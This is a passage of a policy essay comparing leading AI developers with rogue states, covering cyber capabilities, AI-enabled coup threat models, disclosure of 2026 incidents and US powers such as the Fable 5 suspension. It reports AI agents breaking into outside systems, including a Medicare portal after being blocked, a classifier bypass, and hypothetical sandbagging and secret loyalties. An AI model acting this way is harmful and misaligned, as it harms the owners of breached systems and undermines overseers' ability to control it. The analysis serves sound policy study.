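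These results support the premise only in part. Criminal gangs regularly break into company networks, so that ability isn't unique to states. Finding unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chaining them together is closer to a state capability, because intelligence agencies and their specialised suppliers used to do most of that work. Scale also supports the premise, since a thousand runs at $168 each would cost about $168,000, while few agencies could put a thousand skilled people on such a job at once.

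### Chemical and biological weapons

The public evidence on chemical and biological weapons is thinner, and comes mainly from the developers. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. A month later the company filed to go public. *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the filing's statement that Anthropic's most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help malicious actors develop such weapons. Anthropic added that its safeguards are imperfect and that people had got around them in some cases.

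A company that sells shares has legal reasons to disclose serious risks, so the admission deserves more weight than a boast to customers. But it includes no measure of how much the models help. Anthropic also sets its own thresholds for danger. The changes listed in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) include a revised threshold for developing novel biological and chemical weapons.

Being able to help someone build a weapon is different from having one. To threaten a government with a pathogen, Anthropic would need a laboratory, a way to spread the disease and employees willing to commit mass murder. The evidence points instead to misuse by customers, which Smith illustrated with the example of an angry teenager.

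### Cotra's argument

Nothing so far shows that a developer can make a government hold back today, and Cotra does not claim that one can. Her argument in June 2026 was about what could happen when AI takes over the work of improving AI. It has four steps:

1. As AI gets better at attacking, people will need AI to defend themselves, much as the police need cars to catch criminals who have cars.
2. The leading companies are only a few months apart. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, much more progress will fit into those months, so the same lead in time will become a much larger lead in capability.
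3. A company that is slightly ahead at that point could soon have an AI that neither human institutions nor any rival's AI can defend against.
4. The police and the armed forces would then have to rely on that company's AI. Alternatively, the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military.

The fourth step covers both kinds of power, dependence and threat. Cotra thinks dependence would be especially dangerous if the company had trained the AI to be loyal to its chief executive. She compares the result to a US government run by foreign double agents.

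Early evidence for the first step comes from the software industry. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, worked with Anthropic through 2026 to find flaws in its code. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, roughly doubled the previous version's figures for finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic reserves direct access to Mythos for organisations it has approved, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), though business customers can also use the model through a security product. So a private company already decides which defenders get its best tool. Mozilla's dependence is mild, because it could turn to another supplier. Grinstead also said that each round had left fewer bugs to find, which suggests that defenders with early access can reduce the number of flaws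 attackers could exploit.

The second and third steps are forecasts. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a small lead would grow in this way, but she says this depends on how quickly AI improves once it matches human researchers at AI research. If improvement is gradual, rivals and governments will have time to adapt, and the conclusion does not follow.

Cotra would require companies to sell any model they use internally, so that nobody could keep the strongest AI private. She would also require them to train models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop an executive from secretly changing this, and she wants a third party to verify both. But the sales rule would give more people who might misuse it access to a model that can break into hardened systems. She also considers keeping several companies level, but points out that a closer race leaves each of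 them less room to work on safety.

### AI-enabled coups

A company too weak to deter a state from outside might still take it over from within. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a few people, or even one, could use AI to do this. Dictators and plotters have always needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and many of those people may refuse. AI could remove this obstacle by doing their jobs.

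Forethought, a research organisation, identifies three dangers. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey only those leaders. Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems, which would pass them on to the next generation of models. And a few people could gain exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, hacking and planning. The first two dangers require governments or armies to have already put AI into important positions, but a developer could have exclusive access before any army relied on its models.

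Access to the most capable models could narrow to fewer companies, and to fewer people within each company. Rising costs will force some companies to stop competing. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Accelerating research could put one company far ahead, and a government might merge several projects into one. Inside a company, many employees can now use a new model with few safeguards, and the public gets a more restricted version some months later. As models become more dangerous, the company will have good reasons to limit employees' access, but a chief executive could demand an exemption. Once AI does the research, there may be few human researchers left to notice how the chief executive uses the model. The chief executive could also have the model deliberately perform badly in outside tests, so that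 nobody else knew how capable it was.

With exclusive access, the plotters could use AI to design autonomous weapons, hack the army's robots or plan a more conventional seizure of power. Seizing a government can take much less force than defeating its army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters kept the rest of the army from intervening.

All of this assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power. In 2025, Forethought described such AI as far beyond the systems of the time. Judging by AISI's tests, AI has since come closer to that level in hacking, but robots that can replace soldiers do not yet exist.

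The study also complicates the comparison with rogue states, because the plotter might already lead the state. Forethought counts heads of state and military officials among the most likely culprits, and in its longest fictional scenario the man who seizes power was appointed to run a US government AI project. One of Cotra's readers thought full or partial nationalisation of AI companies was much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and worried that nationalisation would also concentrate power. The same worry applies to Daalder's proposal for public ownership. Forethought advises governments not to merge AI projects unless other risks make it necessary, and to buy military AI from several suppliers.

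### North Korea and a leading developer

Thompson's example allows a more direct test. The figures for North Korea below are rough outside estimates.

| | North Korea | A leading AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Governs about 120,000 square kilometres and some 26 million people | Governs none; its offices and data centres stand on land that states control |
| Armed force | More than a million soldiers, and artillery within range of Seoul | No soldiers; models that can attack computer networks |
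| Revenue | A whole economy of around $30 billion a year | Sales of tens of billions of dollars a year, plus investors' money |
| Survivable deterrent | Several dozen nuclear warheads, and missiles on mobile launchers | None known; model weights are easy to copy and hide, but running them on a large scale takes data centres |
| Dependence on others for power and chips | Imports most of its oil, largely from China, and has little capacity to make advanced chips, but builds its own bombs and missiles | Needs a steady supply of electricity and advanced chips, which it mostly buys or rents from other companies |

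A leading developer can have as much money as North Korea, but wealth is a poor measure of this kind of power. North Korea's protection comes mainly from its weapons. A weapon deters a stronger enemy only if it would survive a first strike, and an attacker could not be sure of destroying every North Korean mobile launcher. A developer has no comparable protection, and a government could disable it by cutting the electricity to its data centres.

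Losing outside support would also affect a rogue state and an AI developer differently. North Korea would suffer badly if China stopped trading with it, but it would keep its existing nuclear weapons. A frontier model stops working as soon as the chips that run it lose power. A government could also pressure the companies that rent computing power to the developer.

### Objections, and how far acceleration answers them

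Police can seize a developer's hardware, which is a strong objection to the idea that developers have state-like power, but the objection applies better to training a new model than to running an existing one. Nobody could hide the data centres that training requires. A single run of AISI's December test cost only $168, which suggests that an attack needs fairly little equipment. If executives had hidden a copy of the weights abroad, police could seize every data centre and still miss it. The company would then be a fugitive criminal organisation with one ageing model, no customers and no way to train another. It could still do damage, but it would be more like a hacking gang than a state such as North Korea.

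A simulated attack also falls far short of a deterrent. North Korea's nuclear tests made its threats more believable without making its bombs less useful, whereas demonstrating a cyberattack shows the victim which flaw to repair. The damage from a cyberattack is usually easier to reverse than the destruction of a city, so the threat would have to be enormous to frighten the United States. The executives making it would also live where American police can arrest them. A government's dependence on a developer is a more plausible source of leverage, since it requires no threat.

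That hold would require a supplier with no good substitutes, but developers' leads are short. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's original score on The Last Ones within about a month. AISI found that recent models with published weights performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It expects that open models may reach the level of its December results in 2027, according to Fakti.bg. Once anyone can download such a model, the capability gives its original developer no special hold over a government, although the world may be more dangerous. Britain's cyber agency received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

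Cotra accepts that the leads are short but replies that a lead of a few months could come to mean much more. AISI's figures can be used to illustrate this. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a company three months ahead can handle tasks about 1.6 times as long as its rival. If research became ten times faster and the rival stayed three months behind, the ratio would be about 80. Task length is a crude measure of power, and nobody knows whether research will speed up that much, but the example shows how a small lead could become decisive without getting longer.

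The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called the prospect of such acceleration "a dangerous tipping point" on 30 November 2026. But acceleration would not necessarily keep the rival three months behind. Rivals can train their own models on a leader's outputs, a practice called distillation that Anthropic is trying to prevent, and their research would speed up too. Distillation requires access to the leader's model, so a company that kept its best AI private would be much harder to copy. This is why Cotra wants to make developers sell whatever AI they use internally.

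Even then, the company would depend on outsiders for electricity, chips and data centres while its lead was growing, and the government could cut these off if it knew what the company had built. Cotra's scenario is therefore most dangerous when a developer makes its fastest progress in secret.

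## How much governments can see inside AI developers

The second premise of the comparison with rogue states is that governments cannot see what developers have built. Events in 2026 seem to support it. The Australian government learned from an email that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health portal 84 days earlier. But a government may lack such information either because someone is hiding it, as a rogue state does when it keeps inspectors out, or because the government never required anyone to report it.

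### What developers keep to themselves

Outsiders can see only part of a training run. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but the pictures do not show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report any training run above 10^26 arithmetic operations to the Commerce Department, along with the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

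Internal deployment is harder to observe, and companies may have a commercial reason to prefer it. A model that can do an AI researcher's job may be worth more to its owner if kept in-house than if sold, because selling it gives rivals the same tool. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) therefore expect companies to release less over time and to use some systems only internally. At the time, they had no public evidence on whether companies supervised internal models less closely than public ones.

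There is some evidence that OpenAI has supervised internal work loosely. In July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reported that most of the activity came from a "highly capable, internal-only research model", and that the guardrails on its commercial products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, so the case does not prove that it supervises all internal work this loosely.

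The third thing hidden from governments is the gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) notes that when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it held back for months a model that had reached gold-medal standard in a leading mathematics competition. Some of this delay is useful, since developers need time for safety tests and defenders could repair software before attackers get the same model. But AI Frontiers describes policymakers as "flying blind", unable to follow what internal models can do or check how well companies protect them from theft.

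The gap between internal and public models matters more when progress is fast. At the doubling rate AISI estimated for cyber tasks, an internal model six months ahead can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as those the best public model can handle.

### What happened in 2026, and who learned of it when

Developers' AI agents got into outside systems, or tried to, several times in 2026. The dates show how long others took to learn of each incident. A dash means the accounts discussed below don't give the date.

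| Incident | Date of event | When the developer knew | When the victim or government learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 26 May for earlier escapes onto the internet; 20 July for the attack | By 16 July, without OpenAI's help | 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI named its models later in July |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September, by email from OpenAI | 24 September, from the prime minister |
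| US Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau sites (OpenAI) | Summer | During its review after the Hugging Face attack | In the weeks before 25 September | 25 September |
| US Education Department site (apparently OpenAI) | 17 June | — | 25 September, from the research group Transluce | 25 September |
| Three organisations, in Anthropic's tests | From April | After a review of its logs in July | — | 30 July |
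| Three companies, in a Google test | May | — | — | By late September |

On 16 July, according to Fortune, Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. But an internal OpenAI team had noticed by 26 May that models under test were reaching the open internet, Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. OpenAI later conceded that such signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A regulator who had heard about the May escapes would have had more than six weeks to demand changes before the attack.

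The Medicare breach is the best documented case because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of its own messages about it in November. An internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when the Medicare web portal blocked its access to some information. The agent got in anyway and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, calling the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had accessed patient records.

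OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on the 15th and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard only on the 19th. By then the agency's head of cybersecurity had said he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything without the government's consent. The public was not told for 98 days, and for the last two weeks of that period the government was also withholding the news.

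OpenAI said it stayed silent for a month because it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, withdrew that defence at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him saying it is better to inform people "even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government sites. Kwon's admission suggests that Australia had little means of checking this and had to rely on Anthropic's word.

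Accounts of the American cases conflict over who discovered the activity. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, writes that OpenAI did not notice its agents' activity on US government sites and that Transluce found it. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, report that OpenAI discovered the activity in its own review and that Transluce then supplied fresh details. Both accounts could be true if they concern partly different events. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* says OpenAI confirmed the incidents at the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau, but was still investigating the one at the Education Department.

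Transluce itself told the Education Department about that failed break-in, 100 days after it happened. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) used public web archives and found no case in which agents had obtained non-public information from those sites. It did not confidently attribute all the activity to OpenAI.

Less is public about the other developers. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report, mentions that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported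 incidents months late.

In at least one case, a developer chose not to disclose what it knew. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* says OpenAI officials knew that agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring, but the public found out only when Reuters reported it in September. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the episode because it did not amount to a security incident.

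More often the developer did not know either. This is an important difference from a rogue state, which knows what it is hiding. In June, nobody at OpenAI could have described the Medicare breach to an inspector. The company found it later by going back over billions of training and test runs. By October it was using about 7,000 dedicated processors, costing more than $500,000 a day, to search some 50 petabytes of records, and it had notified more than 100 organisations.

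On 23 October OpenAI said it would stop giving frontier models internet access during training (Campbell 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The change should prevent many accidents, but training will also leave less evidence on the public web for outside groups like Transluce to find. Knowledge of what happens in training will therefore depend more on what the company chooses or is required to report.

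### What the law requires

Most AI rules begin to apply when a developer releases a model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) says that developers usually have to disclose very little while they are developing and using a model internally. Stix and colleagues were more hopeful. They read more than 20 enacted and proposed American and European legal texts and found that, in most of them, a court or regulator could interpret "deploy" to mean more than public or commercial release. The two findings are compatible, since the wording may allow a broader interpretation that regulators have not yet adopted.

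The European Union has the widest powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, request access to source code, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

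Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice promise to give the AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time they release the model, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving it within five days. Developers that don't sign must still obey the Act, but can choose another way to show that they comply.

These duties apply to models that a developer places on the European market. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may not cover the unreleased model that OpenAI blames for the attack. If so, the Commission has strong powers over products but much weaker ones over more capable systems that developers have not released.

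California's law, SB 53, is weaker but covers more of what developers do internally. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule they set. The public does not see these summaries.

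SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the definition is narrow, covering, for example, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and deception by a model that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach injured nobody and probably falls outside it. SB 53 lets the state fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, but gives officials no power to enter the developer's premises or test its models.

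New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline for reporting a safety incident to 72 hours. Illinois passed a law in 2026 that adds independent audits to developers' own reports. An audit could show whether a company follows its published safety plan, but an auditor who visits once a year would not see a model trained and used between visits.

Government testing gives a much closer view of the models, but it depends on the developer's consent. AISI in Britain and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, can test a model before release because the developer agrees to provide it. AISI needed that agreement to run its hardest cyber test on Astra with the safeguards off. No British or American statute specifies which models a developer must submit or when, so a company can withhold its best internal system without breaking a testing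 law. AI Frontiers proposed extending the American evaluations to earlier stages of development.

Most other reporting is also at the developer's discretion. On 16 September OpenAI published a reporting policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of models behaving in unintended ways. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases needing minor investigation within twelve, but sets no deadline for complex ones. The six reports did not include the Medicare breach, as Görgen points out, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia about it six days earlier. Two days after the policy was published, an Australian official who had read about it in the news asked a colleague which category their own breach belonged to.

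Görgen also criticises the accord that President Trump and leading technology executives signed at the White House on 29 September. The accord encourages each company to hire an outside auditor, but the auditor's reports go to a committee that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, identified as the company's own board, and not to any public authority.

Governments demand much more in other dangerous fields. AI Frontiers notes that laboratories handling deadly pathogens are regulated even if they have nothing to sell. Stix and colleagues found rules on risk assessment and internal access for biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides. They recommend that AI developers give government agencies a description of a system's capabilities and safety measures before using it internally.

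### How nuclear inspectors see

Nuclear safeguards are the most developed system for inspecting a dangerous technology that its owners would like to keep private. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons must declare all its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors compare the state's accounts with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. They look for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium.

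This system used to have a weakness like the one in today's AI laws. Before 1991 the agency mainly checked what states had declared, and Iraq passed those checks. After the Gulf War, inspectors with the stronger powers of Resolution 687 found a large secret uranium enrichment programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre the agency's inspectors had visited regularly. A regulator who examines only released models could similarly miss a more capable model running in the same data centre as the product being tested.

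The agency's main response was the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including research on the nuclear fuel cycle and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit undeclared parts of a site, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take samples from surfaces that may carry traces of secret work. California's summaries of internal risk resemble the wider declaration, but nobody has a matching right to visit developers and check the summaries. The protocol is voluntary. More than 140 states have brought it into force, and others have declined.

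North Korea shows what can happen when a state refuses an inspection. In 1992, samples taken by International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In February 1993, the agency asked for a special inspection of two sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's board then reported it to the UN Security Council.

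North Korea never let the inspectors into the two sites, but its refusal was informative because it had already accepted a duty to let them check its declaration. A developer's silence is much less informative where it has no such duty. When Kwon appeared before Australia's parliament in October, the country was still considering whether to make reporting of AI-related cyber incidents mandatory, and he said OpenAI would welcome the requirement.

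The IAEA also aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month, of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched or natural uranium within a year. Each deadline roughly matches the time a state would need to turn the material into the core of a bomb, so that other governments can still act.

By that standard, the 84 days Australia waited would be far too long for the most dangerous material and just within the limit for spent fuel. But AI agents work much faster than bomb makers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did much of their work within 13 hours, according to Metz and Stone, so a monthly inspection could not have stopped them. Inspection is better suited to slower developments. A frontier model typically spends months inside the company before release, which gives an outside tester time to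 learn that it exists and what it can do.

The evidence gives little support to the claim that governments cannot see inside AI developers. The United States had a reporting rule for large training runs but dropped it, AISI has tested some of the most capable models by asking developers for access, and California already receives summaries of internal risk. Unlike North Korea, the leading developers operate in countries whose legislatures could require them to disclose more.

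The Medicare dates help distinguish what governments could not have known from what they had not required anyone to report. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, so a rule requiring prompt notice could have removed at least the last 29 days of the 84-day delay. OpenAI itself apparently did not know about the breach for much of the first 55 days. A law could shorten that part of the delay only by making developers monitor their own agents more closely.

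## Whether governments can make AI developers obey

A government that knows exactly what a developer has built may still be unable to stop it. The third premise of the comparison with rogue states is that governments cannot control AI developers. This may mean that governments lack the power to compel a company, that they have the power but will not use it, or that the company would obey but cannot control its own models. Only a developer that governments lack the power to compel resembles North Korea, which other states have sanctioned and threatened for decades without disarming it. If a government is unwilling to act, the remedy is political, and if a company cannot control its models, making the company more obedient would not make the models safe.

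### The suspension of Fable 5

The clearest test of the US government's power over AI developers came in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for repairing important software before attackers reach it. It released Fable 5 to the general public with extra filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests about cyberattacks.

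Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors, found a way past the filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Accounts of what followed differ. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and the company refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Sacks thought the bypass could turn Fable into a working cyberweapon, while Anthropic described it as a narrow trick that exposed minor, previously known flaws.

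At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving either of two models to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary. It covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including some Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company disagreed with the order but would comply, and argued that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry.

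Lutnick was using export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods, software or knowledge to foreign places or persons. He used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a single company without publishing a rule or inviting comment. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

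It is doubtful that the law allowed this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a regulation about military intelligence users in a limited set of countries, such as Russia and China, yet restricted foreigners of almost every kind. It is also unclear whether letting a foreigner use Fable counts as an "export". Inside the United States, giving technology to a foreigner is an export only if the company "releases" it to them, and someone using Fable types a request and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it.

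The government's best reply is that a rival with nothing more than access to a model can copy some of its abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's essay finds this a considerable stretch, because the same regulations exclude compiled software from the rule on releases to foreigners, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it. Rozenshtein, a law professor writing before the letter became public, called the government's authority plausible. He thought the law fitted model weights best and might also cover dangerous outputs, but he doubted that it covered every use of a running model.

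Anthropic negotiated with the government, and its technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. Another company, Legion Legaltech, filed a lawsuit against the order on 23 June. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still discussing with officials when Glasswing's foreign members could regain access to Mythos 5.

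Anthropic made concessions to get the licence requirement lifted. It trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also rejects more harmless coding requests. According to 9to5Mac, Lutnick cited Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future releases and report malicious activity in the letter ending the requirement. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models.

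The US government made a leading developer withdraw its newest product worldwide in one evening, on a questionable legal basis and for a reason that looks weak. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could write the same exploit code as Fable. Anthropic is an interested party, and nobody outside the government has seen all the evidence. But if the case for withdrawal was as weak as the company claims, Anthropic's obedience is even stronger evidence of the government's power.

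Soon the government could restrict a model's release just by asking. It asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. In *Locked Down*, an essay on AI and the security state, Leicht argues that developers go along with such requests, although no law requires it, because they fear what the administration would do if they refused and because many are alarmed by their own models. He thinks that after June no "sane AI developer" will release a frontier model without asking first.

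The order restricted foreigners' access but did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using the models or training a successor. A developer that kept its best model in-house and let only Americans use it would not have needed a license. Export controls of this kind therefore do little about the scenario that worries Cotra, in which a company makes its fastest progress in secret.

### Other American powers

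The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president make companies accept government orders and put them ahead of other work. It also lets the government collect information from industry, a power President Biden used for his 2023 rule on reporting large training runs. In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic remove its restrictions on Claude, but he chose the supply chain risk designation instead. Anthropic would have had a reasonable defence against an order under the Act. The regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, and Anthropic could have argued that it does not supply a Claude without those restrictions.

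The government has made more use of procurement, its power as a customer. The designation keeps Anthropic out of defence work, but a customer can withdraw only its own business and any other business it can influence. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, three months after Hegseth's announcement, and Prospect reports that the company took market share from OpenAI during 2026. The government can hurt a developer this way, but a developer with many other customers can withstand the loss and refuse to comply.

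The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, as one of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. The commission can compel companies to hand over documents, and it can sue a developer that misleads customers about safety. Under its main statute it usually cannot fine a company for a first violation, and it has no power to license models. Its cases often take years, so it is better suited to punishing conduct than to preventing an accident.

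Seizure is the most drastic option. No president has used it against an AI developer, but presidents have seized other businesses. President Wilson took over the railways in 1917 under a law Congress had passed the year before. President Truman seized the steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled less than two months later that he had no authority to do this without Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fairly for property it takes, and a company like Anthropic could cost about as much as a year of American defence spending. The government would get the data centres and the model weights, but the researchers could resign. Whether the government should ever seize a developer is a question for domestic regulation.

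None of these laws clearly lets a president halt a training run inside an American company. Leicht suspects that a determined president could do a great deal by combining them, and the Fable order shows how far an official can stretch an existing statute before a court intervenes. Congress could pass a law granting this power whenever it chose. Even Anthropic wants a law that lets the government block unsafe releases, as long as the process is transparent and based on technical facts.

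### Reasons for restraint

Congress has not passed such a law, and the president doesn't want general rules. Trump said in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. In May 2025 his Commerce Department announced the repeal of a Biden rule that would have controlled exports of model weights, saying it stifled American innovation. But in June 2026 the department restricted even access to two models.

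Industry pressure explains some of this reluctance. Trump had prepared an executive order giving the government 90 days to review new models before release, according to Prospect. The order he signed instead, on 2 June 2026, asks companies to voluntarily allow 30 days. Leicht says Sacks fought the original version and won a short delay and a shorter review. Developers and their investors also spend heavily on politics. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a political group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry.

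The government also depends on the companies. According to Leicht, Washington needs the leading developers for its strategic advantage and for the stock market, and they need its goodwill to keep competing. The settlement over Fable fits this description. Federal agencies were among the first to get Mythos 5 back. Rozenshtein thought officials wanted a quick resolution because a long ban could weaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and investors would not like a company whose products the government might switch off at any time.

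The government has too few specialists who can judge a frontier model. Leicht calls the relevant agencies "underpowered and underfunded", and writes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department, had seemed close to being shut down before officials found that they needed it. Under the June settlement, Anthropic will assign engineers to work alongside government testers and provide computing power for their research. This will help the testers understand the models but also make them depend on the company they are supposed to check.

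Fear of China gave officials a reason to keep Mythos away from foreigners, but it also makes them reluctant to slow an American company down. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto writes that all the G7 leaders want to stop China from winning the AI race. Yet cutting off foreign customers helps Chinese suppliers. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that China's best models can reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, so a customer who loses access to Fable can switch to a Chinese model.

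These reasons make American control erratic rather than weak. Rozenshtein cites reports that the administration had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. A government that rejects general rules but can still act against a single company can frighten developers without making them any safer, because they cannot tell in advance what it will punish.

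Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, offer a framework for describing this mixture. They observe that AI companies are starting to rival states in political, economic and technical power, but they reject the usual view that one side's gain is the other's loss. The framework has four modes of "power enhancement and erosion", through which states and companies can each strengthen or weaken the other. They apply it to cases from the United States, the European Union, China and Russia.

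In 2026, the Fable order weakened Anthropic for 18 days. The settlement then strengthened the government by giving it earlier access to new models. It probably strengthened Anthropic too, because the company could now say that official testers had found its safeguards extraordinarily strong. Putting Claude on classified networks made the military more capable, but the limits Anthropic had trained into the model also took some decisions away from commanders. A rogue state and the governments trying to contain it rarely strengthen each other in this way, so policies designed for an enemy will not fit much of the relationship between governments and AI developers.

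### Orders a company cannot carry out

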